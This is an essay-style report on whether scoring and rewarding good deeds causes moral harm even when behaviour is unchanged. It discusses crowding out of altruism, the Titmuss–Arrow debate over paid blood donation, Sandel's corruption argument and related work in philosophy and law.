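# Whether Scoring and Rewarding Good Deeds Does a Moral Harm of Its Own

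## What a scored good deed is and what is in dispute

Governments, employers and online platforms sometimes award points for helpful conduct. In this report, a scoring system is one that records acts, assigns them points by rule and attaches consequences to the total. Most arguments about such systems concern whether they work, meaning whether people end up helping more or less. A smaller number of philosophers and legal scholars have asked whether something can go wrong even when they work, since people may do as much good as before but for a different reason.

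A woman has shopped every week for three years for a housebound neighbour, without being asked. Then her town starts a scheme that awards five points for each visit to a housebound resident, and the points lower the visitor's heating bill. She still buys the same groceries on the same morning, and after a year she has 260 points. Has anything become worse? The question is harder than it looks, mostly because people ordinarily talk about several different things in this case as if they were one.

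Prosocial behaviour is conduct that benefits others, whatever its motive, so her visits were prosocial before the scheme and still are. Altruism is acting to benefit another for that other's sake, so it depends on why she goes. A video of her visits before and after the scheme would not show whether she is still acting altruistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* entry uses the word in the same way and sets aside a looser sense, in which a mother bear that defends her cubs is altruistic whatever her motive. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010), in *Altruism as a Thick Concept*, argue that a psychological definition also fits everyday speech better than a behavioural one.

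Psychologists are less consistent about definitions. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021) reviewed 273 articles on the subject in four prominent journals and found a relevant definition in only 70. Those definitions also conflict. One that they quote counts an act as altruistic only if the person doesn't expect it to bring an external reward or avoid a punishment. By that definition, the woman is no longer an altruist once she expects the discount. This makes "scoring destroys altruism" true by definition, which is a poor way to settle the dispute.

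Allowing for mixed motives is more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who slows down near children both because she cares about them and because she fears punishment. Her caution is altruistic, since concern for the children is one of her motives. So the woman can want both the discount and for her neighbour to eat, and still act altruistically. But the points can remove the sacrifice without changing her feelings. The encyclopedia calls an act altruistic in a strong sense when the person believes it will reduce her well-being. If the discount is worth more to her than the lost morning, her act is no longer altruistic in that sense, however much she cares.

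Some ethicists doubt that rewards are compatible with altruism. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human bodies*, a British report on the donation of organs, blood and other bodily material, accepts that some rewards can coexist with altruistic intent, and it defends paying the funeral costs of people who agree to donate their organs after death. *Altruism and reward* (2014) replies that a scheme which leads people to expect a reward works against the altruism the Council wanted to promote, though rewarded donation might still be ethical while organs are short. This argument is stronger about schemes than about the people who use them. A town that advertises a discount is not promoting altruism, but some people who take the discount may still be altruists. A rough test for the woman is whether she would have gone without the reward. Gold, in *How should we reconcile self-regarding and pro-social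 motivations*, uses a similar test to distinguish donors who give out of commitment from those who give for the pleasure of it, and the test can be applied to points too. The answer is clear for the woman's first three years, but we can only guess at it for the fourth.

### Thanks, payments and scores

If the town had only sent her a card, it would have been thanking her for what she had done. An incentive is a benefit or penalty that someone attaches to an act to make people more likely to do it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics puts thanks and incentives far apart on its "Intervention Ladder", which ranks ways of encouraging donors by how much ethical scrutiny they need. Gratitude is on the second of six rungs. Refunding her bus fare would belong on the third, with the removal of barriers. Money that leaves the donor better off is at the top, as are benefits in kind unconnected with the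 gift. The town's scheme would belong there too, because lower heating bills have no connection with groceries.

The political theorist Ruth Grant defines "incentive" more narrowly. According to a Cato Institute review, Grant (2012), in *Strings Attached*, reserves the word for an offer designed to make someone choose differently, and excludes compensation and deserved rewards. The woman's case fits this definition awkwardly. The town designed the scheme to produce visits that would not otherwise happen, but it also applies to her, though she was already visiting. A thank-you can also become an incentive without anybody deciding that it should. If the card comes with a voucher every December, people are counting on the voucher by the third year.

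A payment of five pounds would settle each week's visit, whereas a score adds the visit to a running total and puts it on the same scale as whatever else the town rewards (litter picking at two points, say). Somebody has to record the visit, and a rule has to define what counts as one, so she gets five points for ten minutes at the door and five for the whole afternoon she stayed when his sister died. Payments are crude about such differences too, but nobody compares neighbours by what they were paid in the past, and a running total makes it very easy to compare them.

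It also matters whether she can refuse. If she can ignore the form and pay the ordinary bill, the scheme is optional. An enforced reward system is a scoring system that people cannot leave, or can leave only at serious loss to themselves, as with some of the local schemes in China. A town can create one without ordering anyone to take part, by raising the standard heating tariff and letting points bring the bill back to where it was. Burkart and her co-authors, in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, count behaviour as prosocial only if it is voluntary, so a visit made under enough pressure would not count. The wider definition includes it, which seems better for this purpose, since the neighbour gets his groceries either way and the effect of the pressure is in question.

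### Intrinsic motivation and crowding out

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something for its own sake. The psychologist Edward Deci first defined it as doing an activity for no apparent reward except the activity itself, which, as Gold points out, describes the person's surroundings more than their motive. Deci and Richard Ryan later narrowed it to doing something for the fun or challenge in it. That would exclude the woman, who may well dislike the shopping. Writers on law and economics, including Atiq (2014) in *Why Motives Matter*, use the term more widely to include civic duty, fairness and moral concern, and this wider sense is the one that matters for scored kindness. She might go for her neighbour's sake, because people on her street look after each other, or because she once gave him her word. All three motives are intrinsic in the wider sense, but only the first is altruistic.

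An incentive crowds out an existing motive when it weakens or displaces it, and crowds it in when it strengthens it. Atiq sets out three rival explanations of crowding out. The woman may come to feel that the town controls her Saturdays and that the visit is no longer her own choice. She may notice the points and conclude that they must be why she goes. Or she may find that other people can no longer tell that she visits out of kindness, and so care less about being kind. Gold offers a fourth explanation, that the points give her a new way to think about the visit, as something one does for a discount, and people tend to act on whichever single reason they have in mind. On any of these explanations, she could lose the motive entirely and never miss a week. The number of visits she makes while still earning points is therefore poor evidence about crowding out, and some experimenters have instead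 withdrawn the reward and watched what people did next.

### Harm, loss and wrong

People who dislike the scheme may say that it "damages" something, and the word covers complaints that need different arguments.

A harm makes someone worse off. The neighbour would be harmed if the visits got shorter. The woman might be harmed too, but this is less obvious, because becoming less admirable is not the same as becoming worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an actor who is good at acting. Philosophers call the value of his skill perfectionist, and it is a further claim that acting also has prudential value, meaning that it is good for him. A woman who has stopped caring about her neighbour and now lives in a warmer house has lost an excellence. To show that the scheme harmed her, one has to show that caring about people is part of a good life for the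 person who cares. Many people believe this, and it may be true, but it needs an argument.

A loss means that something valuable has gone, whether or not anyone is worse off. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student of literature who wants people to keep reading Joyce's *Ulysses* because the book deserves it, and who doesn't care whether reading it does them good. Someone could regret the end of unscored kindness in the same way, without claiming that anyone was harmed. The regret is coherent, but it won't matter to anyone who thinks that only effects on people's lives count.

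To wrong someone is to treat them as one should not, which can happen without leaving anyone worse off. For example, the town may have logged the woman's visits without asking her. The Cato Institute review describes a much harsher case from Grant's book. Researchers offered parents of intellectually disabled children care for them in a premium facility if the parents agreed to a study that would infect the children with hepatitis. Refusing need not have left a family worse off. By Grant's reasoning, the offer was still unethical because it aimed to override the parents' inclination to protect their children. Points for groceries are far milder, but Grant treats every incentive as an exercise of power and judges it by its purpose, whether people respond voluntarily, and its effect on their character. The town would have to justify its points on all three grounds even if every resident benefited.

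The distinction matters in practice because a bigger discount might make up for a harm to the woman but would not address the secret logging of her visits. When it assessed rewards for donors, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly separated concerns about the donor's welfare, the threat to the common good and the use of people as means to another's ends.

### The equal-deeds comparison

Complaints about scoring usually include a prediction that people will help less. The equal-deeds comparison removes that prediction by holding the deeds equal, to see whether any complaint remains.

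1. Imagine two towns with the same residents and the same needs, and fix the good deeds. Every visit, meal and lift in one town also happens in the other, for the same people and to the same standard. This has to hold for as long as the scheme lasts, since a single matched year could hide a collapse in the tenth.
2. Score the deeds in one town and leave them unscored in the other.
3. Even out the money. Each household in the unscored town gets the discount that its twin earns in points, but gets it for no reason at all.
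4. Let the motives differ in whatever way scoring would make them differ.
5. Ask whether anything is worse in the scored town and, if so, for whom.

If nothing is worse, every sound objection to scoring is about fewer or poorer deeds, and a scheme that gets more groceries delivered does nothing wrong. If someone is worse off, scoring does a harm distinct from any fall in good deeds. If no one is worse off but something is lost or someone is wronged, there is a separate moral objection to scoring, but calling it a "harm" overstates it.

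In a variant of this case, the motives are equal too, so residents of the scored town care exactly as much as their twins and also collect points. Anyone who still finds the scored town worse is objecting to how the town treats its residents, since the residents themselves are assumed to be no different.

Atiq comes close to this test. He argues that the erosion of intrinsic motives is often regrettable for its own sake, even if incentives turn out to be better at producing the behaviour. He contrasts this with the usual complaint about crowding out, which is that incentives fail to produce the behaviour they are meant to encourage. The moral philosopher David Ross had already separated deed from motive in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, from the Gifford Lectures. In Ross's view, a man who pays his debts from purely selfish motives does that duty just as a conscientious man does. But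 the moral worth of doing it, meaning the credit he deserves for a right act, depends on why he did it.

Debts make the comparison look easier than it is, because fifty pounds is worth the same whoever pays it and why. The comparison assumes that deeds can stay equal when motives change, but some deeds, perhaps the ones people care about most, may not stay equal. A visit, for example, consists partly of attention. A woman who has come for five points may put the bags down, say something pleasant, and fail to notice that last week's bread is still in the cupboard. The comparison also requires counting deeds by what they do for the recipient. Pfattheicher and colleagues note that some researchers go by intention, so that a private prayer for someone's health is prosocial behaviour. On that kind of count, a change in what people intend can change the tally while the recipients notice nothing.

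The neighbour might also find out that she now comes for the discount. If that hurts him, he is worse off even though the visits themselves have not changed. This would be a distinct harm, and recognising it requires no theory about the value of motives.

The comparison helps identify exactly what someone objects to, but it is a poor guide to what a real scheme would do, and it doesn't settle whether the town should go ahead. Someone who thinks the scored town is worse still has to say by how much, and weigh that against the benefit to a housebound man on the next street who had no visitor until the points were introduced.

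### Where the loss might fall

People who think the scored town is worse disagree about what has suffered. Ross's view suggests that it is the deed. Orsi quotes him in *David Ross, Ideal Utilitarianism, and the Intrinsic Value of Acts* as holding that a right act taken alone has no intrinsic value, and that any such value it has comes from its motive. Atiq places the loss in the doer, who becomes less like the person she wanted to be. Richard Titmuss, whose book on blood donation Atiq cites, argues that trade in blood erodes the sense of community that givers and receivers share. Grant asks whether constant incentives undermine active, autonomous citizenship, in which case the loss would be to the doer's freedom. But Atiq finds that most of the writing about crowding out treats good motives as mattering only for what they bring about. On that view, two towns with the same deeds are equally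 good.

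## The view that no distinct moral harm occurs

The simplest answer to the equal-deeds comparison is that the scored town is not worse in any way. Economists have done the most to defend this answer, largely in a dispute about paying blood donors. In *The Gift Relationship*, Titmuss compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood, and argued that selling drives out giving. Two of the four arguments below come from the economist Kenneth Arrow's reply, *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972). The others concern what the recipient can claim and what the helper deserves.

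### Nobody loses the chance to give

Titmuss believed that a market in blood takes away people's freedom to give it. Arrow couldn't see how, since a donor can walk past the commercial blood bank and give at the voluntary one. The argument is short:

1. Opening a market adds the option of selling and leaves the option of giving as it was.
2. Someone who gains an option and keeps all the old ones is no worse off, because they can ignore the new one.
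3. So the market leaves no potential donor worse off.

Gold, in *The Limits of Commodification Arguments*, calls step 2 a basic tenet of microeconomics. By the same reasoning, the woman with the housebound neighbour loses nothing when her town introduces points, because she can leave the form blank and buy the groceries as she did before.

Arrow also asked why a market should weaken anyone's altruism, and thought Titmuss had no explanation. Robert Solow found the idea far-fetched in *Blood and Thunder*, his 1971 review of Titmuss's book. Solow had often skipped the local Bloodmobile, but never because blood was being bought and sold. That is weak evidence, because the people to ask are those who used to give and stopped. But even Peter Singer, who defended Titmuss in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973), agreed that people remain free to give while others sell.

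Step 1 is the premise most open to doubt. Someone can still give a pint of blood after the market opens, but it may no longer be the same act. The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, suggests that where people routinely buy and sell blood, giving it away may come to seem foolish. A donor might even wonder whether it would be kinder to pay fifty dollars for a pint from a homeless person who needs the income. Margaret Radin, a legal scholar whose work Gold discusses, goes further, holding that once a pint costs fifty dollars, giving one becomes like giving fifty dollars. Eric Mack replies that he would rather give his wife a sweater than its price in cash, and that a price tag in the shop doesn't make the two gifts the same.

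Mack seems right about sweaters, but a price might still spoil other gifts. Gold argues that anyone who thinks so needs a mechanism to explain which ones. Gold suggests that money changes how people think about an act, which threatens only goods whose value depends on a fairly fragile shared understanding. The experiments on crowding out can't confirm this, because they measure how payment affects the person who receives it. Step 1 is a claim about third parties, and Gold found no empirical literature on how payment affects their motives.

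The argument also applies only to schemes that people can ignore. If the town has raised the standard heating tariff, a woman who leaves the form blank can no longer visit without reward and still pay the old price for heating. Arrow's reasoning does not support an enforced reward system, and it gives little support to an optional one that publishes everyone's total, because a resident with no points will look like one who does no good.

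### Saving altruism for where prices fail

Arrow's second argument treats altruism as a scarce resource. The Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson had said in a 1954 lecture that economists economise love. As Sandel tells it, Robertson thought that policies which rely on self-interest wherever possible save a society from squandering its small supply of virtue. Arrow wanted to confine the demand for ethical behaviour to cases where the price system breaks down, and wrote, in a passage that Singer quotes, "We do not wish to use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation". Half a century after Robertson's lecture, Lawrence Summers made a similar case in a passage printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *What's Love Got to Do With It?*. He proposed to let selfishness satisfy most wants and to save altruism for families, friends and the social problems that markets cannot solve.

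Arrow's argument from a fixed stock of altruism supports scoring only if altruism used on one task leaves less for others, an incentive can do the first task instead, and people then use the altruism they save on something that needs it more. The first condition is the weakest. Sandel says that no one has proven it, and asks how well a couple would do if they asked little of each other for a lifetime in order to save up their love. Singer, like Sandel, thinks that altruism renews itself with use. Arrow offered no evidence that the stock is fixed, so the argument as he put it is weak.

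A more modest version of the argument does not depend on the psychology. Time is certainly scarce, and so is blood, because a donor can safely give only a limited amount. If points get someone else to help the neighbour, the woman can spend her Saturday with a dying friend who would not want a stranger. But the points save her time only by replacing her. Giving the woman herself points saves no time, because she still spends the morning on the groceries.

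Prices can fail when the buyer cannot check what is being provided. In 1971 no practical test could detect hepatitis in donated blood, so doctors depended on donors to tell the truth about their health. AcaWiki's *Gifts and exchanges*, a summary of Arrow's article, reports that Arrow saw this as the real problem with payment, because it gives donors a reason to lie that unpaid donors don't have. Blood at that time therefore looks like one of the cases for which Arrow wanted to reserve altruism. Visits to the housebound look like another, since the town can check that someone came to the door but not whether they noticed the old bread in the cupboard. Anyone who accepts the economy argument should be more willing to award points for picking up litter than for keeping someone company.

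### What the recipient can claim

Good deeds exist for the people who need help, such as a bleeding patient who needs blood or a housebound man who needs food. If they get what they need, it seems self-indulgent for anyone else to complain about the helper's motives. This argument, probably the most persuasive of the four, depends on three premises: the recipient's claim takes priority over everyone else's, that claim is to the help itself, and how well someone has helped does not depend on why they did it.

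Boston Review's *Giving Economists Their Due*, a reply to Sandel, applies this kind of reasoning to policy. It argues that where there are too few volunteers, a monetary incentive may bring in enough people even if it completely drives out moral motives, and that replacing those motives is then no social evil. The man on the next street, who had no visitor until the points came in, would presumably agree. He would find it strange to hear that the town had considered going without points so that his neighbours could be kind to him freely, because they had not visited him when there were no points.

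The third premise is true of some goods and false of others. Sandel contrasts a bought kidney, which works as well as a donated one if the match is good, with a hired friend, who is not a friend because the payment destroys what the buyer wanted. Most good deeds lie between these two cases. The groceries are like the kidney, but the half hour of talk afterwards is more like the friend. If the neighbour mainly looks forward to the talk, he has a claim on something that points may not be able to secure.

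Recipients can also care about donors' motives for practical reasons. Solow, who was sceptical about most of Titmuss's story, accepted that paying donors must have raised the risk of hepatitis. He cited reports that 3.6 per cent of transfused hospital patients in the United States later contracted it, while no British study found a rate above one per cent. This doesn't damage the recipient's argument, because a patient who prefers unpaid blood for its safety still cares about the blood, and a reliable test would end the preference.

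The argument is weaker when the deeds are equal. It was persuasive because scoring brought help to someone who had none. If both towns do the same deeds, the recipients get the same help in either and have no reason to prefer one. But even if the recipients' claim is the strongest, other people could still have a complaint.

### What the helper deserves

In *Altruism and Desert*, published in the journal *Utilitas*, Sean Clancy argues that uncompensated sacrifice leaves virtuous people worse off than they deserve. The woman gave up about 150 mornings in three years. If good people deserve good lives, she deserved one at least as much at the end of that time as at the start, but the visits had made her life somewhat worse. On this view, unrewarded kindness involves an injustice to the kind person, and the town partly corrects it by lowering her heating bill.

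The argument assumes that virtue deserves welfare, that helping cost the helper something overall, and that people get the reward because they are virtuous. Someone could object to the first assumption that the woman deserves gratitude and admiration, which a heating discount doesn't supply. The second will be false for helpers who enjoy the company. The third is the most doubtful when the reward comes from a scoring system, because points are given for deeds. A man who makes the same visits purely for the discount earns the same 260 points, though he has no virtue to reward. And if the scheme crowds out the woman's concern, the town will be compensating her for a virtue she no longer has.

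So desert supports some rewards better than others. An unexpected gift at the end of the third year would compensate her without changing her reasons for visiting, and it would fall outside Grant's narrow definition of an incentive. Advertising five points a visit in advance goes well beyond what desert requires.

Desert also gives little reason to rank one town above the other in the equal-deeds comparison, because the woman's twin gets the same discount for no reason and is just as well off. The scored town is better only if it matters that the woman gets the discount because of what she did. That may matter, since a deserved prize does feel different from a lucky windfall. But a defender who says this is no longer counting only how well off people are, and a critic of scoring may then ask why the reasons for the deeds should not count too.

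### Whether payment has to be an insult

Some people would object to the points even if all the preceding arguments succeeded, because putting a number on a visit seems disrespectful to both the visitor and the neighbour. Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, in *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), reply that the meaning of money is a convention, and that a market's usefulness can give people reason to condemn the convention. If patients die for lack of kidneys because paying for one seems degrading, that attitude ought to change. Their reply covers only markets that do no other wrong, such as exploiting the seller.

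Brennan and Jaworski draw their evidence from anthropology and history. *The Meaning of Money* (2015), an excerpt from their book published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes the Merina of Madagascar, for whom a gift of cash shows as much thought as a carefully chosen present of the same value. Chinese families give money in red envelopes at New Year. According to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, Americans between the 1870s and the 1930s treated money as a dignified and affectionate gift at weddings and christenings. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that anyone who thinks cash is cold by its nature must also believe that the Merina insult one another without noticing.

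Suppose the people in the town with the points had Merina attitudes to money. The housebound man wouldn't flinch on hearing that his visitor gets a discount, and she wouldn't be embarrassed to take it. Anyone who objected to the points only because they were insulting should have no objection to them in this town, and to that extent Brennan and Jaworski are right.

But their examples are gifts, mostly between people who know each other. Zelizer stresses that it mattered who gave the money, when, and how. The town's points come from an office at a fixed rate, which might seem odd even to people who see cash gifts as affectionate. The examples show that money can express care, but they don't show that a score can.

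More importantly, a convention settles what a payment expresses but not what people feel, which is what crowding out concerns. Two residents of the Merina-minded town may both accept the discount as a mark of respect, though one goes because she worries about the old man and the other goes for the discount. Brennan and Jaworski's own example of a harmless priced relationship is a marriage between two economists who pay each other for services. They specify that the couple love each other deeply, and the example would be much less reassuring without that detail.

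In *Expressive Objections to Markets* (2016), Daniel Layman accepts that the symbolism is contingent and that its value matters less than the benefits of markets, but he still holds that some sales involve taking the wrong attitude to what is for sale. A points table raises a related worry. Jonker discusses a proposal by the philosopher Booth that anyone who accepts a market price communicates, whatever the local customs, that the good is open to that kind of comparison. The town has put visits and litter picking on one scale, and no change of custom would alter that. Whether it is wrong to compare them is a separate question, and councils routinely compare such things when they budget.

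Revising a convention also takes more than one person's decision. The review of *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews readily accepts that someone may be justified in rejecting a culture's code of meaning. A woman who rejects the code can take the points with a clear conscience, but her neighbour may go on being hurt for years. Obtaining kidneys is plainly worth that hurt, but a scheme that mostly rewards visits people were already making may not be.

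### The reductive conclusion

These arguments are meant to support a reductive view of crowding out. It holds that when an incentive weakens a good motive, this is bad only to the extent that fewer or poorer good deeds follow.

The claim that no distinct moral harm occurs is stronger than the claim that incentives are often justified. The Boston Review reply could be correct about blood drives even if something valuable is lost when moral motives disappear, since the extra blood might be worth the loss. None of the four arguments quite establishes the stronger claim. Robertson called love the most precious thing in the world, and the desert argument depends on virtue mattering. The stronger claim would follow from a further premise, that only the benefits people receive from one another's deeds have moral weight.

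Someone who accepts that premise has to take the reductive view that neither town is better, even in an extreme case where, after thirty years, nobody in the scored town cares about anybody else. Every meal there would still arrive hot and on time, while people in the unscored town would do the same things out of affection.

Most people will balk at this. A defender can reply that in ordinary life people who don't care stop helping when the reward stops, so everyone has good reason to be wary of them, and the wariness persists even when the example rules out its cause. This explanation has some merit, because the comparison specifies only what people do while the scheme lasts. It doesn't specify what they would do if the town ran out of money, which a sensible council would worry about. But the explanation would be more convincing if people stopped balking when they imagined the funding as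 perfectly secure, and many probably don't.

Defenders can also describe the loss as one of signaling. An Independent Institute review of Sandel's book argues that payment destroys an act's power to signal something about the person who does it, but that people have countless other ways to send such signals. That explains the loss for someone who gives blood to look generous, but not for the woman, who told nobody about her visits for three years.

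A wider version of the view counts every effect on how people's lives go, including effects that don't come about through anyone's deeds. People who hold it can accept that a neighbour who learns about the discount and minds it has suffered a distinct harm. They would also have to accept a harm to the woman if caring about other people is part of what makes a life go well, and they cannot rule out that harm until someone settles that question.

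A consequentialist, who judges acts and policies by how good their outcomes are, need not hold the reductive view. Utilitarians do count only welfare, and Qizilbash (2019), following Sandel, notes that many of economists' conclusions about policy rest on utilitarian assumptions. But consequentialism by itself doesn't specify what makes an outcome good. A consequentialist can hold that a town whose residents care about each other is a better outcome than one whose residents don't, other things being equal, and the equal-deeds comparison makes other things equal. For that person, the scored town is worse if the points have weakened people's concern, though the town might still be right to introduce them for the sake of the man on the next street. Someone who counts motives then has to decide how many extra visits would make up for one woman's ceasing to care about her neighbour, and there is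 no obvious way to arrive at a number.

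## The view that a community of unpaid givers loses something shared

Arrow considered blood donors one at a time and asked what a market takes away from each of them. Titmuss was more interested in something donors and patients share. If such a thing exists, a person can keep every private option and still lose their part in it. The woman with the housebound neighbour can leave the form blank and carry on as before, but she can't by herself bring back a town where people help each other without earning points.

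### Titmuss's figures

Richard Titmuss, professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, published *The Gift Relationship* in 1970, during a long quarrel with the Institute of Economic Affairs, which campaigned for free markets. Two economists had argued in a 1968 study for the institute that paying for blood could be sensible and humane. Titmuss replied that Britain's unpaid system beat the largely commercial American one on cost, waste and safety, and was also morally better.

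Singer relays the main figures. In England and Wales, donations rose by 277 per cent between 1948 and 1968, and the transfusion service said it had never been aware of a shortage of potential donors. In the United States, the blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less in 1967 than in 1961, while commercial banks collected more. Voluntary community donations fell from 20 per cent of New York's supply in 1956 to 1 per cent in 1966. Japan apparently had no paid donors until 1951, when American forces in Korea needed blood. By the time Titmuss wrote, 98 per cent of Japanese blood came from paid donors, and shortages there were reportedly worse than in America.

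The voluntary share of New York's blood supply fell so steeply that volunteers must have given less blood, unless the total supply grew twentyfold in ten years. But the figures don't show why. Blood banks may have started buying blood because they already had too few volunteers. Some American donors gave to replace blood that a relative had used or to earn credit against their own future needs, and Titmuss did not count them as fully voluntary. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from donors joining these schemes rather than selling their blood. Unlike the United States, Britain also had free hospital care and a national service to organise blood collection. Singer concedes that nobody could run a controlled experiment or isolate the effect of payment from the other differences.

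Later British experience weakens the inference further. Stewart, in *The Price of Blood*, a history of the dispute, notes that Britain still doesn't pay donors, yet in June 2025 a year-old "amber alert" over low stocks was still in force and only 2 per cent of the population gave blood. Payment can't have caused that shortage. Titmuss never claimed that only payment puts donors off, but plentiful blood in the 1960s is now much weaker evidence for the unpaid system than it must have seemed in 1970.

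### What the donors wrote

Titmuss and his colleagues also asked English donors why they first decided to give blood. Nearly 80 per cent of the roughly 3,800 answers expressed a strong sense of responsibility towards other people. One young machine operator wrote, "You cant get blood from supermarkets and chaine stores", and explained that sick people can't get out of bed to ask for it. An insurance agent wanted to give something back for surgical shoes from the National Health Service. A farmer's wife was repaying the stranger whose blood had helped her through two operations, and brought her family along as they became old enough.

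These answers are good evidence of what donors thought they were doing, but poor evidence about payment. The question didn't mention payment, and the survey reached people who were giving in a country without a market. Donors may also have described their motives flatteringly. Singer accepts that they might have kept giving for the same reasons if a market had opened alongside the voluntary service.

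Titmuss also held that someone who gives without pay shows a belief that strangers would do the same in return. This idea has lasted better than his claim about freedom, which Arrow found puzzling.

### Singer's defence

Singer begins by giving up the claim about freedom. He takes Titmuss to mean instead that an unpaid system encourages people to care about strangers and a commercial one discourages it. Titmuss confirmed this reading privately.

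Singer then argues that it is unreasonable to demand conclusive evidence where experiments are impossible, and that once there is some evidence of harm, those who deny it should produce evidence of their own. This is fair advice for a government considering payment, because acting as if payment has no effect on giving is also risky. It is less useful for deciding whether Titmuss was right.

Arrow had asked for a theoretical reason why a market should reduce altruism. Singer finds one in the machine operator's remark about supermarkets:

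1. Where nobody can buy blood, a rich patient depends on strangers' goodwill as much as a poor one does.
2. Once blood is for sale, anyone with enough money can do without that goodwill.
3. A donor can then no longer think that the patient has nowhere else to turn, and for some donors that thought was the reason to give.

This also gives Titmuss an answer to Arrow's claim that a market only adds options. A market lets people sell, but once it exists, donors can no longer give something that money cannot buy, even if they refuse to sell.

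The last step is the claim that altruism renews itself with use, and Singer adds that it atrophies without it. The support is partly introspection and partly an experiment in which drivers passed a woman standing beside a broken-down car. More of them offered help if they had just passed a man changing a tyre for someone else. This shows that seeing someone help prompts others to help, which is not quite the same as showing that altruism grows with exercise. It also doesn't show that payment would have spoiled the effect, because the passing drivers would have had no way to know if the man was earning points.

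Singer's account of dependence on strangers is the most valuable part of the defence, but it fits the town's scheme badly. A market in blood charges the patient as well as paying the donor, whereas the town rewards visitors without charging the neighbours they help. A rich neighbour therefore still depends on other people, though perhaps now partly on the council's budget. Singer praises the National Health Service for strengthening feelings of community, even though it pays its nurses. The insurance agent felt grateful to the public for shoes whose makers were presumably paid. Solidarity of this kind seems to depend more on whether people in need have to buy help than on whether the helpers are rewarded.

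A defender of Titmuss can answer that the agent needed some way to give something back, and found it in giving blood without pay. Singer writes of "at least this vital area" in which people rely on goodwill. That is a reason to keep some important kinds of help free of rewards, and a town could do that while still giving points for picking up litter.

### Sandel's corruption argument

Sandel extends the complaint beyond blood. A market in children would be unfair, because richer couples would outbid poorer ones. But Sandel thinks it would be objectionable even without the unfairness, because pricing children would erode the norm that parents love them unconditionally. Qizilbash describes a broader form of this corruption argument, in which people degrade higher goods by reasoning about them in ways that suit lower goods. This form doesn't require money, so it could apply to a points table.

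Sandel gives a fiscal and an ethical reason to worry when payment displaces civic feeling. The fiscal reason is that public spirit is cheap, and a government that loses it must pay a lot for the same behaviour. This reason concerns getting things done, which the equal-deeds comparison sets aside. The ethical reason is that civic norms have value of their own. Sandel's example is a community that a government pays to accept a nuclear waste site. Paying the residents bypasses persuasion and the kind of consent that people reach by discussing the risks and the country's need for the site.

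That may be a better example than blood donation. Two villages could accept the same waste on the same terms, one after a month of debate in the village hall and the other as soon as it sees the payment on offer. The first village plausibly has something shared that the second lacks, which is the discussion. But a government could hold the discussion and also pay, so payment corrupts only if people who expect it stop bothering to debate.

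Sandel also appeals to Aristotle, who taught that people become just by doing just acts, and to Rousseau, who thought citizens grow more devoted the more their country asks of them. Rousseau's claim supports unpaid service fairly directly. Aristotle's supports it less well, because people in the scored town do the same acts as their twins. If practice makes people kind, a man who starts visiting for the points might become kind too.

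Brown (2016), in *Social values and the corruption argument against financial incentives for healthy behaviour*, separates two claims that Sandel conflates. *Efficiency corruption* occurs when an incentive reduces the behaviour it was meant to encourage. *Value corruption* occurs when a lower norm replaces a higher one, which can happen even if the behaviour increases. Only value corruption could make the scored town worse when the deeds are equal.

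Brown doubts that Sandel's evidence shows a loss of something shared. In one of Sandel's main examples, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Sandel argues that parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as a fee. The researchers who ran the study explained it differently. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they kept arriving late, and they learned from the fine that the consequences wouldn't be very serious. Brown adds that the centres were private and charged monthly fees, so money had been part of the relationship from the start. The researchers counted late arrivals but had no comparable measure of how parents regarded the teachers.

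Brown also asks how anyone can rank motives. A man who will save a drowning child only for £100 plainly cares about the wrong things, but few people say that of a doctor who works for a salary. Norms that don't involve payment can also be bad, as in communities where a taboo discourages women from breastfeeding. Many mothers in one scheme that rewarded breastfeeding told interviewers that they weren't doing it for the incentive and that the scheme made them feel valued. Brown suspects Sandel of some chauvinism about which reasons count as higher.

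The ranking objection is weaker outside Brown's own subject, incentives for healthy behaviour. There may be no right motive for jogging, but most people can say why it is better to visit a lonely man because he is lonely. The objection about evidence applies equally to kindness and health. The breastfeeding study gives critics of scoring a small reason for caution, since it suggests that people can take a reward as a sign that others appreciate them.

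Brown reads Sandel as holding that markets diminish these norms irreversibly. The American blood supply is a counterexample, or close to one. In *Last Best Gifts*, Healy describes how Titmuss's book helped bring about the National Blood Policy of 1973, which aimed to collect all whole blood from volunteers. For decades afterwards, most Americans still believed that the country bought its whole blood, though it relied mainly on volunteers. Whatever effect payment had had on giving, enough people were willing to donate once the policy changed.

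### Gifts that a court could enforce

Contract law has a similar problem. Under the doctrine of consideration, courts in common-law countries generally enforce a promise only if it is part of a bargain. If an uncle promises his niece a thousand pounds out of affection, the courts usually won't make him pay. *Recent Defenses of Consideration* (Wessman, 2008) examines the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg's argument that affectionate promises between relatives and friends should remain unenforceable.

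Suppose a court would enforce the uncle's promise, and he pays on the agreed day without anyone threatening to sue. His niece can't tell whether he paid out of love or to stay out of court, and he may not be sure himself. The money was supposed to express his affection, but it no longer does so clearly. Eisenberg concludes that making such promises enforceable would impoverish the "world of gift" even if nobody sued.

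Points have a similar effect on the woman's visits, because they give her neighbour a second explanation for them. Her concern and the groceries may be exactly the same as before. Eisenberg's argument is therefore unusual among complaints about rewards, because it still applies in the variant of the equal-deeds comparison where the residents of the two towns also have equal motives and differ only in what they can know about one another.

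Wessman replies that nobody could ever be sure of the uncle's motive. Even if no court could enforce the promise, the uncle might pay to avoid a row, to protect his reputation or to go on thinking well of himself. People judge each other's motives from words, actions and long acquaintance, and they can still do this when a promise is enforceable, as business partners with contracts do.

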